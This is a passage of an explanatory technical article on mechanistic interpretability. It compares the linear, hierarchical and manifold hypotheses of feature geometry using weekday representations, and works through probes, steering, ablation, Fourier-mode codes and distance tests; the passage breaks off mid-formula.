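# Experiments that distinguish linear, hierarchical and manifold features in neural networks

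## The three hypotheses and the tools that test them

Features are the properties of an input that a neural network encodes internally, such as the language of a sentence, its mood, or the day of the week it mentions. Researchers disagree about the form these features take. The linear hypothesis is that a concept is a direction in the space of the network's internal states. The hierarchical hypothesis is that the vector for a specific concept, such as "dog", is the vector for a general concept, such as "animal", plus a vector at right angles to it that distinguishes dogs from other animals. The manifold hypothesis is that the values of a concept lie along a curve or curved surface, with each position representing a different value.

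The disagreement matters in practice because the standard methods for reading or changing a network's internal states assume one of these forms, usually directions. A method can work tolerably well even when its assumption is false, so a successful experiment may be weaker evidence for the assumption than it appears. The days of the week are a convenient test case because there are only seven of them, they run in a cycle, and they divide into workdays and weekend, so all three hypotheses apply.

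### Activations, layers and centroids

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a stack of layers then updates these vectors. At each token position, a layer computes a result from the current vector and information from earlier positions, then adds that result to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

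An activation, h, is the vector at one layer and one token position, and the choice of both affects what an experiment finds. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and found that information about the starting day moved from that day's token to the last token of the prompt at around layers 15 to 17. Changing the activation at the "Monday" token after those layers will therefore have little effect, whatever shape the weekday code has.

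A single activation also carries much besides the concept of interest, such as the wording of the prompt. Averaging removes some of it. The centroid of a concept value k is the mean activation over the n prompts x that share that value:

μ(k) = (1/n) Σ h(x)

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) groups questions by their answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday. Engels and colleagues group activations by the day named in the question. Both methods produce seven groups of weekday activations, but a claim about "the weekday centroids" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the activations were grouped by the answer or by the day in the question.

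### Probing, steering, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier or regression that reads a concept from an activation. In its linear version the prediction ŷ is

ŷ = Wh + c

In probing, the experimenter fits the matrix W and the offset c on labelled examples, then measures accuracy on new ones, without changing the network's computation.

The other tools change an activation in mid-run and let the remaining layers proceed from the altered vector h′. Steering adds a vector v at a chosen strength α:

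h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the difference between two centroids, say μ(Friday) − μ(Tuesday). Patching brings in material from a second run. Let g be the activation at the same layer and position on another input, and let P be the projection onto some subspace, that is, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and discards the rest. Then

h′ = h + P(g − h)

If P is the identity matrix, g replaces h entirely. When the subspace is smaller, only the part of h inside it changes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace from data. The formula rotates both activations, swaps a set number of coordinates and rotates back.

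Ablation removes the contents of a subspace:

h′ = h − P(h − m)

Here m is the value that replaces what was removed. Zero ablation sets m to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the average activation over the dataset, which usually keeps the result closer to what later layers normally receive.

Lee and colleagues separate two claims that experimenters often conflate: that a feature has become linearly readable at some layer (formation), and that later computation relies on that representation to produce the output (use). A probe provides evidence only about formation, while steering, patching and ablation provide evidence about use, provided that the altered activation still resembles one the network could produce on its own.

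### The linear hypothesis: one direction per value, or one direction for a quantity

The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the step from "man" to "woman" in a network's vector space nearly matched the step from "king" to "queen", as if gender were a fixed vector that one could add to any male word. The pattern was patchier than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) traces the modern hypothesis to that early work and gives its general form, a weighted sum of feature vectors. With a constant bias b, this becomes

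h = b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction of one feature and each c its coefficient in the current input.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022 by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, popularised this picture. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This works because only a few features are active at once. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

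The equation covers two quite different codes. In the per-value form, every value of a concept has a direction of its own:

h = b + c·v(k) + other features

Monday has one direction and Tuesday another, and c records how strongly the day is present. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet is of this kind: strengthening it turned the model's text towards the bridge. In the graded form, one direction serves the whole concept and the coefficient is the value itself:

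h = b + q·v + other features

Gurnee and Tegmark's findings on the latitude and longitude of places, and on the release dates of books, fit this pattern. For weekdays, q might run from 0 on Monday to 6 on Sunday. If the per-value directions are perpendicular and equally long, all pairs of days are equally distant, whereas on the graded line Sunday is six times as far from Monday as Tuesday is.

The linear hypothesis has a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Smith drew this distinction in the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. Smith later wrote that the essay should have rejected the strong version more confidently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes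 that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformer language models, though directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

The weak version, which claims only that some features are directions, is hard to refute because its defender can say that any counterexample was never one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim of linearity should specify a model, layer, feature, dataset and error tolerance. The choice of feature alone can change the result. When Nanda and colleagues probed a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing "my piece" from "your piece".

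### The hierarchical hypothesis: a general concept plus a refinement

Word-vector analogies need pairs of opposites such as "man" and "woman", but many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the linear account to these concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. A direction has no length, so the sum of two directions is not well defined. They set the length by requiring that all tokens with an attribute have the same dot product with its vector, which makes "cat" exactly as much an animal as "dog". They expected this to hold only approximately in practice.

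With lengths in place, concepts can combine. If ℓ(w) is the vector for a general concept w and z is a special case of it, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(w) + r(z), with r(z) perpendicular to ℓ(w)

A weekday code of this type would store Saturday as ℓ(weekend) + r(Saturday) and Tuesday as ℓ(workday) + r(Tuesday). The two terms in each sum are at right angles because pushing a model towards "animal" should not change the odds of "mammal" against "bird". Park and colleagues proved that the right angle follows from this requirement. They also estimated vectors in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific.

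The hypothesis as they state it has two restrictions. First, angles depend on the choice of coordinates, and they measure angles after whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the model's output-token vectors equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Second, the theory concerns the last layer, where activations are multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Lee and colleagues object to the habit of citing it in support of claims about middle layers. An experiment that looks for a hierarchy at layer 12 does test an extension of the theory that nobody has derived.

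### The manifold hypothesis: a position on a curve

A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. The hypothesis replaces the coefficient on a direction with a position on such a set:

h = b + s(u) + other features

The intrinsic coordinate u says where on the manifold the current value lies, and the function s maps that coordinate to a point in activation space. For weekdays on a circle of radius R, with e₁ and e₂ as perpendicular unit vectors,

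s(u) = R·cos(2πu/7)·e₁ + R·sin(2πu/7)·e₂

so that Monday is u = 0, Tuesday u = 1, and u = 7 arrives back at Monday. One number fixes the position, although the circle needs a plane to lie in. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a less tidy case, in which a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The count is a single number, but its curve ripples through several dimensions, which keeps different counts distinguishable without giving each a dimension of its own.

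Engels and colleagues brought the circles to wide attention in 2024, when they found days, months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles in GPT-2, and days and months in Mistral 7B. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that winds around a line as it advances. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from an interpretability company, lists further curves and surfaces for colours, rhymes and the evolutionary tree of species, and calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable".

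Wurgaft and colleagues construct the curve s by compressing activations to 64 dimensions, computing the centroids and fitting a smooth spline through them. A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven distinct points, in any order, so the weekday fit alone is not evidence for the manifold hypothesis. The hypothesis also claims that changing the coordinate u changes the meaning, and that the stretches of curve between the centroids are part of the representation.

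### Why the hypotheses overlap

The three hypotheses are mostly compatible when written as equations. The per-value equation can reproduce any seven weekday centroids exactly, whether they lie on a circle or are scattered at random, if v(k) = μ(k) − b. A circle lies in a plane, and any seven points lie in a flat subspace of at most six dimensions. The hierarchical code is a linear code in which special cases share a general vector and refinements are orthogonal to it. The graded form is a straight manifold, with s(u) = u·v.

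The word "linear" adds to the confusion. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that earlier writing had conflated being one-dimensional with being linear in the mathematical sense. Features that are linear in the mathematical sense combine by addition, and a stronger instance of a feature is a longer version of the same vector. Olah considered this second property more fundamental, and a circle can have it if the angle represents the day of the week and the distance from the origin represents intensity. The plots by Engels and colleagues resemble a cone, with intensity as the radius. A graded line, on which position represents the day, fits this definition less well because lengthening the vector changes Tuesday to Thursday instead of making Tuesday stronger.

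A representation can also be both curved and additive. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) models a network's estimate of a mean and a spread as a base point plus one curved term for each quantity. Engels and colleagues also keep the weighted sum of the linear hypothesis but allow its terms to have several dimensions. They count a group of directions as one such term only if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog.

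Researchers still disagree about which structure the network computes with and which one predicts the effects of interventions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that ordered circles of months can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs ordinary one-dimensional features, so the network need not use the ring in any calculation. It allows for exceptions in which directions hold coordinates such as a sine or cosine. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) likewise holds that single directions are compatible with the observed manifolds and should suffice to rebuild them. Its examples recover curved shapes from a handful of latents in a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, though exploratory inspection guided the choice of latents. Wurgaft and colleagues argue instead that interventions should target the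 geometry itself. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) accepts that the weekdays are arranged in a circle but disputes that the code is continuous between them.

A plot that shows a circle does not establish that the model uses the circle to compute. GPT-2's representations of the weekdays lie in order around a ring, but in tests by Engels and colleagues the model answered only 8 of 49 weekday sums correctly, about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B, which has a similar ring, answered 31 correctly.

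## Writing predictions that can fail

The claim "the model represents the weekdays on a circle" is true of both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but only Mistral can do weekday arithmetic, so the claim predicts little about either model. It doesn't specify which activations should form the circle, how round the circle must be, or what should happen to the output when an experimenter moves an activation along it. A researcher has to specify these before the experiment, because it is easy to make almost any result fit afterwards.

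### Naming the model, the location, the feature and the data

Of the items that Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity to specify, the feature needs the most detail: a set of possible labels, a rule that assigns each input x its correct label y(x), a loss that scores errors, and a tolerance ε. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some matrix W and offset c satisfy

average over the dataset of loss(W h(x) + c, y(x)) ≤ ε

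This covers only how a representation forms. For a claim about how the network uses it, the researcher must also specify an intervention on h and predict how the output will change.

A claim about weekdays might be that a linear probe applied to the weekday token in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B identifies the day with at most 2% errors in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". The model, layer and sentence come from *Spokes, not a Ring*, and the 2% tolerance is invented. The claim can fail, but it is a poor test of the linear hypothesis against its rivals, because a linear classifier can separate the seven days whether they are represented as perpendicular vectors, points on a circle or points on a straight line.

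Features that share a name may differ. In one study, "gender" referred to the change from "king" to "queen", while in another it referred to gender bias in sentences about nurses. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which the relation between a country and its capital was linear but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. This is probably because countries and capitals appear together more often in the training text. A result for one model may not hold for another, since the training data or architecture may differ.

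### How a feature definition reversed a verdict

The best-known example of a result that depended on how the feature was defined comes from Othello, where linear probes recovered "my piece" and "your piece" far better than black and white. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style network to produce legal moves, then trained probes on its activations to label each square black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did this with high accuracy and linear probes did badly, so the board state looked like a non-linear feature.

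In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the network but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. With the old labels, non-linear probes reached 98.7% accuracy and linear probes reached 62–75%, compared with 61.8% for always guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game. With the new labels, linear probes already reached 90.9% at the first layer.

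A little algebra explains the gap. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 on odd moves, when Black plays, and −1 on even ones. The colour of a disc is then the product m·t, with +1 for black. If the activation holds m and t as separate terms, a non-linear probe can multiply them, but a linear probe can only add them.

Weekday sums have the same problem. The answer to "two days from Monday" is the starting day plus the offset, modulo 7. If the activation holds the starting day and the offset as two separate terms, and the dataset contains all 49 combinations equally often, the best least-squares linear probe for the answer gives every day the same score, one seventh. A linear probe for the starting day can still be perfect, so two experimenters who probe for different variables could reach opposite conclusions from the same activations.

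Redefining a feature after seeing the results is risky, since someone who tries enough labels will eventually find one that looks linear. Here the rules of Othello gave the new labels independent support, because they make "mine" and "yours" the natural distinction for finding legal moves, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out. Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this distinction. They added probe directions to the activations to flip a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the intervention. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later extended the probing to seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

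### Deciding when two representations are the same

Suppose that two networks store the weekdays in the same arrangement, except that one is a rotated or stretched copy of the other. Whether they share a representation depends on which differences the researcher chooses to ignore. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this choice is part of the claim. Their specification has four parts:

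- The equivalence group is the set of transformations that the researcher treats as mere changes of description, such as rotations.
- The object is the kind of thing the claim concerns, for example a vector to add, a probe, a line or a plane.
- The procedure computes the object from activations, for example by subtracting one mean from another.
- The predicate is the statement about the object, such as "these two vectors are perpendicular".

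Transforming the activations and then running the procedure must give the same object as running the procedure and then transforming its result, and the transformation must not change whether the predicate is true. Shifts and invertible linear maps preserve the number of dimensions that a set of points spans. Only shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles, and uniform rescaling changes distances.

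It matters whether a direction is a steering vector or a probe weight, because the two can change differently when the coordinates change. A steering vector is a displacement, like a distance in metres, while a probe weight is a rate, like points per metre. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the distance by 100 and divides the rate by 100. In general, if every activation h becomes Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe weight w must become A⁻ᵀw (A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed) to give the same scores.

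Suppose a steering vector v and a probe's weight vector w are both (1, 1). Adding v raises the probe's score by 2, and the cosine between v and w is 1. A change of units that stretches the first coordinate tenfold turns v into (10, 1) and w into (0.1, 1). Adding v still raises the score by 2, but the cosine falls to 0.20, so the two vectors are now nearly perpendicular.

Cosines and lengths depend on an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines angles and distances. The linear hypothesis does not specify one, because its usual versions describe a constant displacement, a linear readout or a weighted sum of vectors, none of which requires a notion of angle. Using the ordinary dot product of the stored numbers is therefore an extra assumption, and so is the whitening that Park and colleagues use for their hierarchy. Either may be reasonable, but the researcher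 should state which one they are using.

Angles are unsuitable for predictions at some locations in a network. A transformer's attention heads compare token positions by taking dot products of "query" and "key" vectors. In the ordinary form of attention, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and compensating in the keys leaves the model's output unchanged, so the angle between two keys reflects one choice of parameters rather than the function the model computes. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, so angles can still be studied there. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, but they add that anyone who wants to generalise should show that the angles are stable across training runs.

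The object a claim is about can also change during a study. Yao and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who computed a single difference-in-means vector for refusal in chat models. When they added the vector to activations, its length affected the result. For ablation they normalised it, so only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked, but they tested claims about different objects, a vector and a direction.

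### Reading a concept and changing it

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far the two kinds of vector diverge in practice. They compared directions of the form

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the mean activations of two classes, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids noisy dimensions, which helps a probe. A large λ gives the plain difference between means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models, and held the side effect on unrelated text fixed so that no direction could win by disturbing the model more. In 59 of the 60 combinations, steering favoured directions closer to the difference between means than probing did.

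One study set criteria in advance for the success or failure of each hypothesis, and allowed for an inconclusive result. When it transferred directions from one model to another, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, and the difference between means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. By the criteria set beforehand, nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive, despite the apparent advantage for probes.

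Accurate linear probes are not evidence that features are at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which linear probes can recover the weights. Suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). These vectors are 45° apart, but the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both features perfectly, because each probe only has to be perpendicular to the other feature's vector.

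Linear accessibility also requires more dimensions than non-linear recovery. If at most k of m features are active at once, a non-linear decoder needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions to recover them, whereas linear probes need roughly k² log m.

### Seven days under four codes

The days of the week illustrate the rival predictions. Each of the four codes below assigns one vector to each day. The distances are calculated from the codes' definitions, not measured in any model.

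| Code | Vector for a day | Distance between two days | Rank after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | One of seven perpendicular unit vectors | 1.414 for every pair | 6 |
| Hierarchical | A unit vector for "workday" or "weekend", plus a unit vector for the day, all perpendicular | 1.414 within a group, 2 across groups | 6 |
| Circle | A point on a unit circle, in calendar order | 0.868, 1.564 or 1.950 for days one, two or three steps apart | 2 |
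| Graded line | A number from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) times one unit vector | The difference between the two numbers | 1 |

The distance between two days on the circle is 2 sin(πd/7), where d is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round. Rank after centring is the number of dimensions the seven points span once their mean is subtracted. It cannot exceed six, and noise raises it to six in almost any real dataset, so a prediction about rank needs a threshold below which a dimension counts as empty.

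Two ratios together distinguish the four ideal codes. The distance from Sunday to Monday, divided by the distance from Monday to Tuesday, is 1 for the orthogonal code and the circle, 1.41 for the hierarchical code and 6 for the line. The distance from Monday to Thursday, divided by the Monday–Tuesday distance, is 1 for the orthogonal and hierarchical codes, 2.25 for the circle and 3 for the line.

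These ratios depend on the inner product. The orthogonal and hierarchical codes each consist of seven points that span six dimensions, and an invertible linear map plus a shift can turn any such set into any other. A researcher who treats all these maps as changes of coordinates therefore cannot tell the two codes apart. Whitening the seven centroids with their own covariance also removes the difference, because it makes all 21 distances between them equal. The circle and the line keep their lower rank under any invertible map, so they remain distinct from the other two codes and from each other.

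Real centroids will not match any code exactly. On a perfect circle, neighbouring days would be 51.4° apart, but *Spokes, not a Ring* measured gaps between 44.3° and 59.8° in Llama-3.1-8B. Whether those gaps are close enough to call a circle depends on the tolerance, so the researcher should choose one before measuring.

### From a circle to a simplex

The circle and the orthogonal code look like opposites, but they are two ends of one family. Any code in which the distance between two days depends only on how many steps apart they are has the same shape as a sum of three circles:

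h(k) = Σₙ aₙ [cos(2πnk/7)·eₙ + sin(2πnk/7)·fₙ], for n = 1, 2, 3

Here k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and the vectors eₙ and fₙ are all perpendicular unit vectors. The term n = 1, called the first Fourier mode, goes round its circle once a week. The others go round two and three times. The power of a mode is aₙ², and the squared distance between days d steps apart is

4 Σₙ aₙ² sin²(πnd/7)

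If all the power is in the first mode, this reduces to the plain circle. If the three modes have equal power, the sine terms add up to 7/4 for every d, so all the days are equally far apart. The seven points then form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, and the orthogonal code has the same shape after centring.

A code for the seven days can also be any mixture between a ring and seven equidistant points. If the first Fourier mode has half the power and the other two have a quarter each, with a total of 1, then days one, two and three steps apart are at distances of 1.39, 1.54 and 1.64. This code spans six dimensions and its distances are nearly equal, yet a plot of its two largest principal components shows a perfect ring. A ring in such a plot therefore doesn't show how much of the code lies outside those two components.

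There are reasons to expect mixtures in real models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied related words, such as the names of the months, and found that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on their distance in the calendar. They proved that simple word-embedding models trained on text with this pattern learn a sum of Fourier modes, and found similar geometry inside large language models. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months, higher modes have less power. For seven equally spaced days, exponential falloff at any rate puts between one third and two thirds of the power in the first mode. A pure circle would therefore need another explanation, such as a limit on the number of dimensions or further processing by the model.

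Word embeddings of the months show a mixture of the first and second modes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports two planes in which the months form circles, using embeddings computed from a Wikipedia corpus of 17 million tokens. Successive months were a median of 31° apart in one plane, close to the 30° expected for the first mode, and 66° apart in the other, compared with 60° expected for the second.

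A prediction about seven centroids should therefore give the share of power in the first mode, with a margin of error, instead of choosing between a circle and seven directions. The hierarchical code and the graded line lie outside this family because they treat some pairs of neighbouring days differently from others.

### What the codes predict for each test

The predictions below assume that later layers read each code as its definition implies. "Workday vector" means the mean of the five workdays minus the mean of all seven days, and Monday's refinement is Monday minus the workday mean. "Spread" is the sum of the squared distances of the seven days from their mean. An asterisk marks predictions in the same row that are identical or too close for a noisy experiment to tell apart.

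A weekday step and a step for an unrelated concept, such as the language of the text, add under all four codes, so combining them cannot distinguish the codes. The additivity test in the table therefore reuses a weekday step on another day. The orthogonality test can separate the orthogonal code from the hierarchical one only if the experimenter also tries a false grouping. If Wednesday to Sunday are treated as one group, the angle for Wednesday stays at 90° in the orthogonal code but becomes 107° in the hierarchical one. The 44% in the ablation row depends on giving the group and day vectors equal length, and longer group vectors would raise it.

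| Test | Orthogonal | Hierarchical | Circle | Graded line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity: add the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday | Equal mix of Tuesday and Thursday* | Equal mix of Tuesday and Thursday* | Thursday, pulled towards Wednesday | Friday |
| Orthogonality: angle between the workday vector and Monday's refinement | 90°* | 90°* | 121° | 0° |
| Interpolation: halfway along the straight line from Sunday to Tuesday | Equal mix of Sunday and Tuesday* | Equal mix of Sunday and Tuesday* | A weakened Monday | Between Thursday and Friday |
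| Ablation: share of the spread lost on removing the direction with the most spread | 17% | 44%* | 50%* | 100% |

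## What probes, plots and sparse autoencoders can and cannot show

Most researchers look for the weekdays in recorded activations with a probe, a plot or a sparse autoencoder before they steer or ablate anything. These methods take little effort and have supplied much of the evidence for all three hypotheses, but several of them give the same result whichever code the network uses. The figures for the ideal weekday codes are again calculated, not measured.

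### A linear probe reads all four codes

Suppose a researcher trains a linear classifier to name the day in an activation h. A simple version gives each day k the score

score(k) = μ(k)·h − ½|μ(k)|²

and picks the day with the highest score. That is always the day with the nearest centroid, because the squared distance from h to μ(k) equals |h|² minus twice the score, and |h|² is the same for every day. A linear probe can therefore identify any seven distinct points, provided the noise is small compared with the distances between them.

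Without noise, the circular, orthogonal, hierarchical and graded-line codes all give 100% accuracy, so accuracy alone is no evidence for any of them. On the unit circle, the dot product of Monday's activation with each day's centroid is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four days. In the orthogonal code, it is 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day. In the hierarchical code, it is 2 for Monday, 1 for the other workdays and 0 for the weekend days. The second term of the score is the same for all seven days in these three codes, so the correct day always scores highest. On the graded line, the second term differs between days, but the correct day still has the highest score. For example, an activation at 2, the position of Wednesday, scores 2 for Wednesday and 1.5 for Tuesday and Thursday.

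A yes/no probe for a single day is slightly more informative, because it fails when the days lie along a graded line. Any threshold that accepts Thursday also accepts at least three other days. Overall accuracy can hide this failure, since a probe that always answers "no" is right for six of the seven days, which is 86% accuracy.

A table of which days the seven-way probe confuses is more useful than the probe's overall accuracy, because the table preserves the pattern of distances between days. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction. On the circle, a Monday activation lands closer to Tuesday's centroid than to Monday's 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Wednesday's and 0.06% for Thursday's. In the orthogonal code, the figure is 0.9% for each of the other six days. In the hierarchical code, it is 0.9% for another workday and 0.04% for a weekend day. Real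 noise is rarely equal in all directions, so real confusions may match the distances less closely.

### What random labels correct

Probes can also succeed by memorising. A probe trained to tell nouns from verbs may learn a list of words, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang proposed detecting this with control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them.

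In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used this method on 12 linguistic concepts at 19 stages in the training of two Pythia models. They measured each probe's selectivity, which is its score on new examples of the real task minus the score of a second probe on the control task.

Selectivity is uninformative for weekday names because the identity of the word is the concept. If the control task relabels Monday as "Thursday", Tuesday as "Sunday" and so on, a probe learns the new labels as easily as the old ones, so its selectivity is zero under all four codes even though the day is perfectly readable. The control is more useful for answers to questions such as "two days from Monday". A researcher can give each of the 49 combinations of day and offset a random answer and measure how much of the probe's accuracy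 memorising could explain.

Random labels can provide some information about geometry if they define groups. A probe for "weekend" succeeds under all four codes, but the weekend is only one of 21 possible pairs of days. In the orthogonal and hierarchical codes, a linear probe can separate any pair from the other five days. On the circle it can separate only the seven pairs of neighbouring days, and on the graded line only Monday–Tuesday and Saturday–Sunday. Testing all 21 pairs can therefore distinguish the circle from the orthogonal code, although small components outside the circle's plane can make every pair separable if the noise is low.

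A control task cannot show that the network uses the information a probe can decode. Wang and colleagues compared selectivity with Concept Energy, which measures how strongly the gradients of the next-token loss concentrate in the probe's subspace, also relative to a control task. Concept Energy usually peaked at or before the steepest rise in selectivity. For several concepts, selectivity then stayed high while Concept Energy fell. A concept can therefore remain easy to decode after the loss has become less sensitive to its directions.

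### Distances between centroids

The 21 distances between the weekday centroids carry more information than probe accuracy, but noise distorts them. If each centroid is an average over n prompts, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each of D dimensions, then

average measured squared distance = true squared distance + 2Dσ²/n

The extra term is the same for every pair, so noise makes the days look more equally distant and makes any code look more like the orthogonal one. With 4,096 dimensions, σ = 0.05 and 20 prompts per day, the term adds 1.02 to every squared distance. On a perfect circle, the distance from Monday to Thursday is 2.25 times the distance from Monday to Tuesday, but the measured ratio would be about 1.65.

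To remove the bias, the researcher can split the prompts into halves A and B, compute two sets of centroids, and estimate the squared distance between days i and j as

(μ_A(i) − μ_A(j)) · (μ_B(i) − μ_B(j))

If the noise in the two halves is independent, it averages out. An estimate can be negative, which means the data cannot distinguish that pair of days.

### What a plot can hide

Researchers more often plot the centroids on two principal components. Seven points have 360 possible orders around a ring, if direction and starting point don't matter, so calendar order is unlikely to arise by chance in a single plot. But someone who looks at three planes in each of 32 layers has 96 plots. If these were independent and the order were random, the chance of finding calendar order in at least one would be about 23%.

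Plots can also miss a circle that is present in the activations. When Engels and colleagues examined the last token of weekday sums in Mistral 7B, the leading components showed no obvious circle for the answer. They then fitted a regression that predicted the activations from the starting day and the offset, treated as separate categories, and subtracted its predictions. The top two components of what remained at layer 25 showed a clear circle of answers, which larger signals from the question had hidden.

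A ring can also fit a hierarchical code. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found that "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday on the weekday ring, and "winter" between December and January on the ring of months. These positions fit a continuous calendar, but a hierarchical code would also put "weekend" at equal distances from Saturday and Sunday and farther from every workday, so the position of "weekend" does not distinguish the two hypotheses.

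### Testing whether a feature is irreducible

Engels and colleagues count a feature as irreducible, and so truly multi-dimensional, only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. Real data rarely split perfectly, so their test uses two scores. Both describe a cloud of points f in a plane, where each point has coordinates a and b after a rotation.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations:

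S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one coordinate reveals about the other. A low index means that some rotation makes them nearly independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum is over directions v and offsets c. E is the average over the data, and ε, set to 0.1, determines the width of the band. A high index means that many points have nearly the same value along one direction, as they would if that direction belonged to a feature that was usually absent.

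Engels and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder for layer 7. They sorted its roughly 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions, then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. For each cluster they computed both indices in up to four planes of neighbouring principal components and averaged the results. To estimate mutual information, they tried 1,000 rotations and counted points in a 40 by 40 grid. The clusters for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by S × (1 − M). The months fell to 105th under a different way of combining the scores.

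These ranks are good for features the researchers had already found by eye, but they aren't evidence of a circle in particular. Engels and colleagues describe the weekday points as clustered at the corners of a heptagon. Seven equally common, very tight clusters there would have a separability index of 1.95 bits on a fine enough grid. Seven tight clusters scattered at random in the plane would typically score 2.52 bits and so look even less reducible. The heptagon scores lower because some rotations line up three pairs of days at once, whereas rotating a random scatter usually lines up only one pair at a time.

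The mixture index has a different weakness, because its value depends on how many dimensions the researcher keeps. A line can pass through at most two corners of a heptagon, which gives an index of 2/7, or 29%. The previous section's code with half its power in the first Fourier mode also scores 29% in its leading plane, where it forms a ring. When the researcher keeps all six of the code's dimensions, a flat slice can contain any six of the seven points, so the index rises to 86% and the same code looks like a mixture.

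Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and do not involve interventions. They also could not explain why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. In Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 of some 2,700 clusters by hand, and only the clusters for days and months stood out.

### Learning the shape with the probe

An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year a song came out. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the probe choose its own targets instead. If z is the concept value, such as the year, the Manifold Probe searches for a function f and a linear readout of the activation h that minimise

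average of (f(z) − w·h − b)²

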